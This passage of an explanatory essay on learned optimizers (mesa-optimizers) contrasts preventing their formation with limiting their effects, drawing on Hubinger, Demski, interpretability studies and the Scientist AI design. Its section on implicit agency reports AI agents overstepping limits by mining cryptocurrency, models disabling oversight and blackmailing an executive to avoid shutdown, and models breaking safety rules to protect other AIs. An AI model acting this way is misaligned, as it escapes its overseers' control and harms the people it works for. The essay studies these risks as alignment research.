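# Preventing learned optimizers from forming versus constraining what they can do

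## Learned optimizers and the two places to intervene

A learned optimizer is a trained neural network, or a part of one, that searches among options for those that score well on some objective. Training can produce this search procedure without anyone writing it, if searching helps with the task. The objective that guides the search may then differ from the one the developers intended. Developers can respond in two ways. *Prevention* is any measure meant to stop a learned optimizer from forming during training, and *limitation* is any measure meant to bound the effects of one that may already exist.

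Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced most of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a learned optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the procedure that produced it. A mesa-optimizer is a network that runs an optimization algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a little agent inside the network.

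### Two optimizers and two objectives

An imaginary network, the forecaster, estimates how likely a given bank is to fail within three months. Its developers have records of many banks from past decades, each labelled with what happened to the bank. The network takes a record up to some date and outputs a probability, and a loss function measures how badly that probability fits what happened. With logarithmic loss, if the bank did fail, a forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, while a forecast of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the developers publish the network's forecasts, and depositors, investors and regulators act on them.

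Gradient descent is the *base optimizer* here. It searches through possible settings of the weights for low loss on the records, which is the *base objective*. The resulting network may hold only a large stock of learned regularities, so that falling deposits and a sinking share price push the probability up. Such a network is not an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They reserve the word for a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for elements that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably holds water in, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger conceded that optimization is notoriously hard to define and described this definition as a deliberately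 mechanistic choice among several.

Suppose the forecaster does search. It considers many candidate probabilities, estimates how well each would match the bank's eventual fate, and outputs the best. The criterion it uses to choose is its *learned objective* (or mesa-objective). This criterion and the base objective agree on the historical records, since a number computed today cannot change what happened to a bank in 1991. Once forecasts are published, the two can differ. Say the honest estimate for a shaky bank is 0.4, which has an expected loss of about 0.67. If publishing 0.95 would set off a run that is certain to sink the bank, then 0.95 has a loss of only about 0.05. A network that selects the answer that will best match events would publish 0.95, and the bank would fail because of the forecast.

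Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a maze. A system earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or for the red objects, because training did not distinguish the two. They call a learned optimizer *pseudo-aligned* when its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They also compare this to natural selection, a base optimizer for reproductive success that produced human brains with their own objectives, including, for some people, having no children. They offer this only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold under close scrutiny.

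### From training to effects in the world

A learned objective can matter to anyone outside the computer only if the network has some way to act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use *affordances* for the extent of a system's possible actions, and so for its capacity to bring about outcomes. A single affordance is one means of affecting the world, such as an output channel, a tool, a memory or network access. Their example of a mind with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but unable to act. Many such patients can in fact spell out messages with their eyes, so even here a very narrow channel may remain. Bengio and colleagues also note that a system confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because its operators talk to it.

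The forecaster has one affordance, a published number. That looks like very little until people start moving money because of it. The full route from its training to a bank run has five stages:

training → weights → outputs → channels → effects in the world

Training sets the model's weights. The weights and a bank's record together determine the output, such as 0.95. A channel, such as a website or a data feed to trading firms, carries the output to people and machines. The effect is the withdrawals they then make.

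In prevention, the developers change the data, the loss function, the architecture or the rule for choosing among trained versions, so that gradient descent does not produce a network that picks answers for their effects. Limitation leaves the weights unchanged and restricts the network's outputs or how they are used. For example, the developers might send the forecasts only to a regulator, publish three broad risk bands instead of a number, or withhold any forecast when a separate check estimates that publishing it would raise the chance of a run. Retraining a network counts as prevention here because it changes the weights, even if it happens years after the first release.

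Prevention and limitation require different knowledge. A developer who relies on prevention needs some reason to believe that the trained weights don't implement a search for answers that have particular effects. The published forecasts may not help, because an honest forecaster and a strategic one can both output 0.4 for months. A developer who relies on limitation doesn't need to understand the weights, but has to know every channel through which a forecast can have effects, including a trader who phones a friend at the regulator. Successful prevention stops the system from selecting answers for their effects, but it doesn't make forecasts harmless, since a forecaster that does no search and honestly reports 0.7 can still start a run.

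The effects of a network's forecasts can also influence which version of the network developers keep. Suppose they publish forecasts from ten versions, each for a different group of banks, and keep the version whose forecasts came true most often. A version whose forecasts start bank runs then has an unintended advantage. Much of the work on prevention consists of keeping such effects from influencing selection.

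### Three meanings of "no optimizer"

A developer who promises that the forecaster contains no optimizer might be promising any of three things:

- *No internal search.* Nothing in the network generates candidate answers, evaluates them and selects among them.
- *No goal-directed behaviour by any means.* The outputs do not steer events toward an outcome, whatever computation lies behind them.
- *No goal about the world outside the task.* The network may search as hard as it likes for the answer that the evidence best supports, but what happens to the bank afterwards plays no part in the scoring.

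In practice, a system can fulfil one of these promises without the other. A forecaster might run through a hundred possible histories of a bank's loan book to find the one that best explains its accounts. This is internal search without any goal about the bank's future. Steering without search takes more explaining, and the researcher Abram Demski gives the clearest account of it in a direct response to the 2019 definition.

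Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that the usual notion of an optimizer conflates two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try any option in its search space and gets a score for each one it tries, and only its final output is judged. His typical example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. A *control* process follows a single path. For example, a heat-seeking missile repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it cannot fly the route twice and keep the better attempt, and each adjustment changes which later adjustments are possible.

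Demski then describes a progression of five cases. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, in that it achieves intricate things in a changing environment although no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may carry a simple model of where its target is heading, but it probably computes its course from formulas without comparing alternatives, though Demski is not sure how real missiles work. A chess program considers many moves and evaluates each. Only the chess program counts as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere earlier in the progression. The chess program also shows why people so easily confuse selection with control. Playing a single game well is a control problem, and the program solves it by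 running a selection process internally. Demski knows of no better way to build a powerful controller.

For trained networks, the distinction yields *mesa-search*, a learned optimizer in the strict sense, and *mesa-control*, learned steering that involves no search. The forecaster could perform mesa-control with a very simple mechanism. Suppose it publishes a new figure every morning and its inputs include the previous day's withdrawals. If it learned to raise the next figure whenever withdrawals fell short of the last forecast, it would push the bank toward the failure it had already announced. It would not need to compare candidates or have a model of a bank run, because it would adjust the published figure much as a thermostat adjusts a heater. A developer could not rule out this behavior by proving that the network does no internal search.

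How much the gap matters depends on the kind of harm. Demski expects that a controller without search could still cause severe misalignment, though not through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He cautions that nobody understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident of this. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he went further and claimed that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search. If he is right, training must avoid a wider range of networks to prevent mesa-optimizers from forming.

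The distinction is not sharp. Demski tries several ways to make it more precise and finds exceptions to each. The best version separates processes where only the end result counts from those where every step counts, but natural selection, which he regards as clearly a selection process, looks more like the second kind. He also observes that "selection" describes what goes on inside a system while "control" describes how effective it is from outside, so the two words may mark two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object. A commenter on the post pointed out that a system that searches for plans within a badly wrong model of the world may optimize nothing outside that model.

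Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by search, but they write in a footnote that their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Search therefore matters to them mainly as a sign of such an objective. For safety, the useful guarantee is that a system has no goals about the outside world and does not steer it by simpler means either. Ruling out search is only one possible way to get that guarantee, and it would limit what the system can do if hard problems need search.

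### From containing an oracle to training one without preferences

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier distinction between *capability control*, which restricts what a system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes the goals it pursues. Capability control includes confining a system, keeping its abilities low, and installing tripwires that shut it down. Most forms of limitation are capability control. Prevention fits the scheme less well, because motivation selection assumes the system will have goals and aims to make them good, whereas prevention aims for a network with no goals of the relevant kind.

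In 2019, in the last of five posts based on their paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues wrote that preventing mesa-optimizers altogether "might be the preferred outcome" if the base objective is an imperfect measure of what people want. A network that optimizes nothing may not push a flawed objective to the extremes at which it stops producing good results, so some errors in the objective become tolerable. They did not claim to know how to prevent mesa-optimizers, and they called their work speculative. A commenter asked whether a network without any such optimization could still solve problems unlike those in its training data. According to the reply, that question was open, but mesa-optimization was likely to be inevitable in any safe general AI that could compete with less careful designs, so developers should plan on getting a mesa-optimizer and have a very strong account of why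 it will be aligned. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a later post, describes the core problem as the lack of an argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimizers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to supply an argument of this kind. It attributes the danger to *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and names two sources: training on human text, which may teach a network to imitate human drives, and training that rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. According to the paper, earlier work on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions, tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. The paper proposes carrying out the training itself under containment, so that the system is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

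Their design, the Scientist AI, is built around the Predictor, a trained network that assigns probabilities to statements and takes no actions. It can forecast what agents will do, and even what its own published answers will cause, without selecting answers to bring anything about. This is the honest version of the bank forecaster, and it depends on a training process that never favours a candidate network because of what happens when people use its answers. The Scaffold, ordinary code that people can audit, calls the Predictor and supplies whatever agency a task needs. A Guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to withhold an answer when releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. The design therefore intervenes in both places. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor, with or without an inner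 optimizer, would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is very unlikely to produce one. They do not promise that the Predictor contains no inner search. Their claim covers misalignment in the Predictor itself, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds on top of it.

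## How training produces internal search

Gradient descent will build a search procedure into a network only if searching lowers the training loss and a series of small changes to the weights can produce the procedure. Hubinger and colleagues listed the conditions they expected to favor this. Their argument was theoretical because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Other researchers have since examined the internals of trained networks and found planning in some.

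### Conditions that favor search

Some tasks don't need search. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and training can store those rules in the weights. Chess has far too many positions for a short list of rules, and the best programs of 2019 for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues think a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, given realistic limits on computing power.

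Training can work out good responses in advance, or it can produce a network that searches for a response when a situation arises. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favors precomputed responses. This advantage shrinks as situations become more varied, because a precomputed rule has to work in every situation the network may encounter, while a search only has to solve the current one.

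Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. If a network has to output a path through one long maze, a list of every turn takes a lot of space, but a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though the training data contained only one. Neural networks lean toward simple solutions, partly because developers penalize large weights or make parts of a network share them, and partly because networks tend to fit simple functions even without these measures. Compression helps only if the task has structure, so a classifier trained on random labels would gain nothing from it.

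The model class also has to contain a search procedure that training can reach. A lookup table that learns the output for each input separately will never search. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and networks with recurrence or memory can run them for more steps, so limiting depth and memory is one way to prevent search. Even when a network can represent search, training may not find it, because gradient descent moves in small steps and a partly built search algorithm may not lower the loss.

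Hubinger and colleagues add that training on human data may encourage search. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need computations that resemble planning, which it could reuse to produce its own outputs. This could happen to the bank forecaster if it learned to predict what depositors will do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system.

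### The bit-budget model

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument about varied tasks into a simple mathematical model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own search.

Suppose the forecaster has to deal with N kinds of bank, and each kind needs its own rules. Training has P bits to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can use f(x) of these bits to build a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuned rules. No rule helps with more than one kind of bank, so each kind receives only 1/N of them. The search procedure works on whichever bank is at hand and contributes all x bits every time. If training selects the x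 that gives each kind of bank the most optimization in total, the result is

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0.

When f is smooth and the budget doesn't run out, the best value x* satisfies f′(x*) = N. One more bit of search takes f′(x) bits away from the rules, which leaves each kind of bank with f′(x)/N fewer bits. Extra search therefore gives a net gain as long as f′(x) is smaller than N.

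As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a search procedure of strength x takes 200 + 5x² bits. The 200 bits encode basic machinery that does nothing until it is complete. A network without search uses all 1,000 bits for rules.

| Kinds of bank (N) | Bits per kind, rules only | Best x with search | Bits per kind, rules and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 80.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 18.5 |
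| 100 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

Search overtakes stored rules once there are 64 kinds of bank. With 100 kinds, rules alone supply 10 bits, enough to single out one policy in 1,024, while rules and search together supply 13 bits, enough for one in 8,192. With 1,000 kinds, it is best to use the whole budget for search. The model assumes that training finds this optimum, but gradient descent might not, because it would first have to put the 200 bits into machinery that doesn't yet lower the loss.

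Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and state several of its weaknesses. N is vague, since two situations can share their broad features and differ in every detail. A real network has limited computing power when it runs, which limits x. The model also assumes that the effort needed to find a search procedure barely depends on how varied the environment is, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs.

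That last assumption is the most doubtful. Practical search relies heavily on knowledge of the particular problem. For example, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once is hard in general, but easy when each condition involves only two variables and the algorithm exploits this. A network that must learn such shortcuts for every kind of bank has more to learn as N grows, so search loses some of its advantage. Search also picks good actions only if the network can predict their consequences, and the model doesn't account for wrong predictions.

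Still, stored rules cannot replace search in every task. In one hypothetical game, the player starts with a random string and adds an A or a B ten times. A cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each addition, and the player wins if the final string begins with a 1. There is no known pattern to learn, so the player has to try some of the 1,024 possible sequences. Most real tasks are less extreme, and a large enough collection of heuristics may do well on them.

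### Imitating goals and being rewarded for outcomes

The bit-budget model gives a reason for search to form but doesn't explain why it would serve one objective over another. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, offers an account of where unintended goals could come from. The paper contrasts implicit agency with *explicit agency*, in which developers wrap a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done, and anyone who inspects the system can see the loop.

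According to LawZero, implicit agency enters during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of human writing. Much of this text comes from people pursuing goals, including bad ones. The model learns what goal-directed writing looks like and absorbs some of the drives in it, such as the wish not to die. Reinforcement learning later rewards the model for results such as correct solutions or instructions followed. In LawZero's account, this strengthens the implicit agency acquired in pretraining, pushing the model away from reproducing the whole range of human text and toward acting as one coherent agent.

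LawZero cites several cases as evidence. In a December 2025 preprint, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. In experiments, models have disabled oversight mechanisms and blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. These cases show that models can behave in ways nobody specified, though LawZero concedes that some of the experiments were contrived. They are weaker evidence for LawZero's account of the causes because, as it acknowledges, such studies tend to find signs of implicit agency without tracing them to the architecture, the training or the data. The behavior also doesn't show whether the models were searching internally.

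*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides the measurements behind LawZero's claim that reinforcement learning pulls a model away from prediction. The paper compares two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions adapted by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news, the adapted models predicted consistently worse than their base models, even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text closest to their new role. The adapted models still predicted worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection.

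The adapted models predicted their own text much better than the base models did. When they continued it, their most likely next token had an average probability of almost 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For each prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60 percent of the adapted models' answers. Many answers shared whole phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases *anchor spans* and interpret them as an implicit outline that keeps a long answer on course. The base models showed no such structure, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model produced equally varied text.

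Li and colleagues think this trade-off may be fundamental. Their argument starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s for an agent that chooses its actions well:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here R is the immediate reward for action a, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the sum runs over possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. If these probabilities are the same for every action, the sum is too, and planning ahead cannot improve the choice. Planning becomes more useful the more an agent's actions determine what comes next. When a model writes a long answer one token at a time, its own randomness is part of its environment, so it does better if it makes its future text predictable. A model that predicts arbitrary documents well must instead preserve the uncertainty about what comes next.

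This supports the claim that training for action reduces predictive accuracy, at least for the models in the study. It doesn't establish that the adapted models search, because they could produce anchor spans from a memorized outline without comparing alternatives. A simple classifier could read the next few tokens more accurately from the adapted model's activations than from the base model's, but Li and colleagues attribute this to text that is easier to predict. Their argument also assumes that the network's capacity is fixed, and they tested only RLHF, on a few models. Training a network only to predict text would avoid rewarding outcomes, but the network would still learn from the writing of people who pursue goals.

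### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

The most detailed evidence that search can form by itself comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). They trained it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, rewarding it for playing well without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of how the game responds to moves. The DRC nevertheless played better when it had extra time before its first move. Heuristics rather than search might have explained this improvement, so later researchers examined the network's activations.

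Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Probes given the activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one.

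To test whether these plans caused the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the long one. Changing the third layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8 percent of the time when the routes were for the player, and 80.6 percent when they were for a box. Alterations based on untrained probes succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 percent of the time, respectively. The plans also became readable at the stage of training when extra thinking time began to help.

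Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Training had also apparently taught the network to take extra time to plan. Early in a level, the agent often walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. The plans in its activations improved faster during these circles than at other comparable moments. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared.

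In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless doubted that the network was searching. By their definition, a network searches only if it produces several whole or partial candidate plans, predicts how each would turn out and picks the best. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. They had low confidence in their finding that the network did not search explicitly, and noted that the network might be using a different heuristic.

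A later analysis of the weights led the same group to a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed how the network stores and builds its plans. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them hold the paths of boxes and of the player. A high number at some square in a "right" channel means that a box on this square will go right. The network builds a plan in the following way:

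- It activates a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
- Learned filters extend these fragments square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and turn a path mainly when it can't continue straight.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
- Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

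The researchers tested this description by altering the network. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. The network had only seen boards of 10 by 10 squares, but strengthening the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level. The researchers also found the main components in four other trained networks.

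Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They argue that the strength of a path's activation works much like an estimate of the path's value, which would help explain why the earlier attempt to find separate values failed. The case that the network meets the 2019 definition is good but open to dispute. The network generates alternatives and selects among them, but no separate component represents its objective, so a strict reader might still describe it as an elaborate set of heuristics.

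The learned criterion also differs slightly from the reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. It illustrates how a learned objective can differ from the training objective, but both objectives are about putting boxes on targets. Nobody has found anything in the network that resembles a goal about the world outside the puzzle.

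Sokoban also suits this kind of network unusually well, because the network's grids of activations match the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, and in a network without recurrence. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve them.

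They changed each position slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. If the answer got much worse, that square had held important information. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average drop for the most important of the unrelated squares was 0.55. A simple probe could also predict this later move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

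These experiments test whether the network represents one future line of play, not whether it compares several. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports that it considers alternative sequences, which is closer to full search, though this behavior depends heavily on the position.

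A network can look ahead successfully and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would make if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move, but the network's final output was a different one. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 such positions and found that look-ahead still worked normally. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Its late layers increasingly favored safe play, giving more weight to factors such as king safety. When the researchers steered the activations against this preference, the network recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

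Finding a search procedure inside a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Inferring a network's internal abilities from its behavior is also risky. An observer who saw only Leela's final moves would have concluded that it could not find these checkmates and sacrifices.

Leela is weaker evidence than the DRC that search arises without developers intending it, because Leela's move-proposing network is trained to reproduce the results of a search and the DRC was not. Sandmann and colleagues explain that developers train the network to match how often a tree search visited each move in past games, and looking ahead is an obvious way to match those counts.

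### Language models and failures to learn search

Evidence about language models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model represents candidate rhyme words before it begins the second line, then writes a line that leads to one of them. When they suppressed the chosen word, the model ended the line with a different one. This planning spans a handful of words and serves to produce the rhyme the user requested. Taufeeque and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt researchers studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

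Other networks have had trouble learning to search even when the task called for it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find connections in graphs. With well-chosen training examples, the networks learned a procedure in which each layer enlarged the set of points reachable from a given point. Larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor having the networks write out intermediate steps solved this. According to a 2024 summary by Taufeeque and colleagues, Brandon Knutson and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on mazes generalized poorly and did not implement correct algorithms.

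The DRC has similar limits. With a modified output stage that accepts larger boards, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every level 16 by 16 or larger, however much computation time it had.

These failures fit the idea of reachability. A task can reward search while gradient descent finds only a partial version of it, or one that works only within the range of the training examples. But the failures occurred in small networks with narrow training, so they provide little evidence about what much larger models can learn. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it was unresolved whether they internally optimize a goal.

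## Training that gives no reward for consequences

Even if developers cannot keep search out of a network, they can decide what training rewards. The Scientist AI design relies on training that compares the Predictor's answers with a target that depends only on evidence gathered beforehand. Bengio and colleagues claim that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They support this claim with a theorem that turns part of their argument into a bound on a probability.

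### Facts and claims in the training data

A language model learns from text as people wrote it, so if the internet filled up with pages declaring that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI's data first goes through *contextualization*, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scientist AI*. This step rewrites each source as a true statement and labels it as one of two kinds. A *factual observation* reports a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. A *communication act* reports that a named source said something, with the place and date. In one of the paper's examples, the record is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. This record is true even though the claim in it is false. As the paper notes, more flat-Earth pages would only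 improve the network's model of the people who write them.

For the bank forecaster, a press release saying "deposits are safe" would become "the bank's chief executive said on 3 March that deposits were safe". The bare statement "deposits are safe" stays in the system as a *latent variable*, which nobody observes directly but which may explain what people did observe. A second trained network, the Explainer, proposes these latent variables. Whenever a record contains a claim x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among its candidate explanations, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. The Predictor therefore gets practice with factual statements even in fields where most of the evidence is what people have said. People later ask their questions in the factual form, so they get an estimate of whether deposits are safe rather than a guess at what an executive would say.

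Contextualization is a response to LawZero's worry that networks pick up human drives by imitating human text. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation may explain "peer preservation", in which some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this served no goal a user had given them. Contextualization leaves goals in the data. The Predictor has to model the executive's motives to judge his press release, but it should learn them as facts about the executive.

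Only experiments can show whether a network would keep "x is true" apart from "people say x". Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor factual explanations because they compress the data better. For example, missing cash can explain a journalist's story, a regulator's letter and a customer's complaint, which would otherwise need three explanations. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that a latent variable's meaning drifts during training. The design also requires the Predictor to start from random weights, because an existing language model has already learned from text without these labels.

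### A fixed target and a ban on feedback

Developers fix a dataset Dₙ of n records before training begins. They also choose a *prior* P₀, which assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world and favors models with short descriptions. Together these determine the *posterior*, the probability of a statement y in a context x once all the records count as evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

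The posterior's answer to a query doesn't depend on who asks or what they do with it, though nobody can compute it exactly for interesting questions. Training minimizes a loss J(Q) that is zero only if the Predictor Q gives the posterior's answer to every query. The paper states the conditions J must satisfy but doesn't settle on one formula. The general idea is to penalize probabilities that conflict with the records or with each other.

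The posterior can be wrong. If the records omit a loan, the posterior may give a bank a 0.1 chance of failing when anyone who knew about the loan would say 0.9. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it follows from the evidence and not from its own consequences, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

Under the central rule, Requirement 3.36, the loss, the procedure that updates the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the realized, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Developers who want to keep the best of ten forecasters would have to compare them on the historical records, not on how many of their published forecasts came true. They may add what happened after a release to a larger dataset for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence. A developer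 who preferred one training recipe because its last product had done well in the market would be reintroducing selection based on consequences.

The word "predicted" in the rule matters as much as "realized", because a network with no connection to the outside world could still learn to reduce the errors it expects to make later. Bengio warns that such a network would gain from biased answers that persuade engineers to give it more computing power. The paper suggests preventing this by splitting the loss into one part for beliefs about the records and their causes and another for beliefs about the future. A *stop-gradient* then keeps errors in the second part from changing the beliefs in the first. For example, the network would learn from past cases how banks fail and then apply this knowledge to next year. Bengio and colleagues have not analyzed whether this method is enough to satisfy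 their formal version of the rule.

Forecasts that affect what they forecast need separate treatment. The Predictor learns to answer questions such as "how likely is this bank to fail if we publish 0.4?", where the published figure is an intervention from outside. The Scaffold then looks for a figure q that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(bank fails | publish q).

Several figures can pass this test, such as an honest estimate of 0.4 and a self-fulfilling number close to 1. The Scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences and picks the figure that expresses the least certainty about the future. Either rule would select 0.4. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting the network to answer these "what if we published q" questions accurately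 is an open problem.

### Consequence-invariance

Requirement 3.36 is a rule about computer code. Bengio and colleagues find a mathematical property to accompany it by asking what should stay the same when equally likely futures are swapped.

Suppose a fair coin will decide next year whether auditor A or auditor B inspects the bank. If one swaps A and B throughout the future, the result is a world with the same past and the same prior probability. Such a swap is a *prior-preserving shuffle*. Formally, it is an invertible map σ from possible worlds to possible worlds that leaves every past variable alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. It turns a Predictor Q into a shuffled Predictor σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the swapped one:

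(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

*Consequence-invariance* means that shuffles make no difference, and it can hold for three things:

- a Predictor, if σQ = Q for every shuffle σ;
- a loss, if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every Predictor and shuffle;
- a training process, if a step from σQₜ₋₁ to σQₜ is always as likely as a step from Qₜ₋₁ to Qₜ.

A Predictor that gives auditor A a probability of 0.7 is not invariant, because its shuffled version gives A only 0.3. A loss that measures accuracy scores both versions the same, since each is 0.2 away from the correct value of 0.5. A loss that added a bonus for every inspection by auditor A would score them differently. The design requires only the loss and the training process to be invariant. The Predictor can't be expected to be invariant during training, because a network with random weights makes lopsided errors from the start.

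The posterior does have the property, and the proof takes one line. A shuffle leaves the past alone, so σDₙ = Dₙ, and it preserves the prior, so

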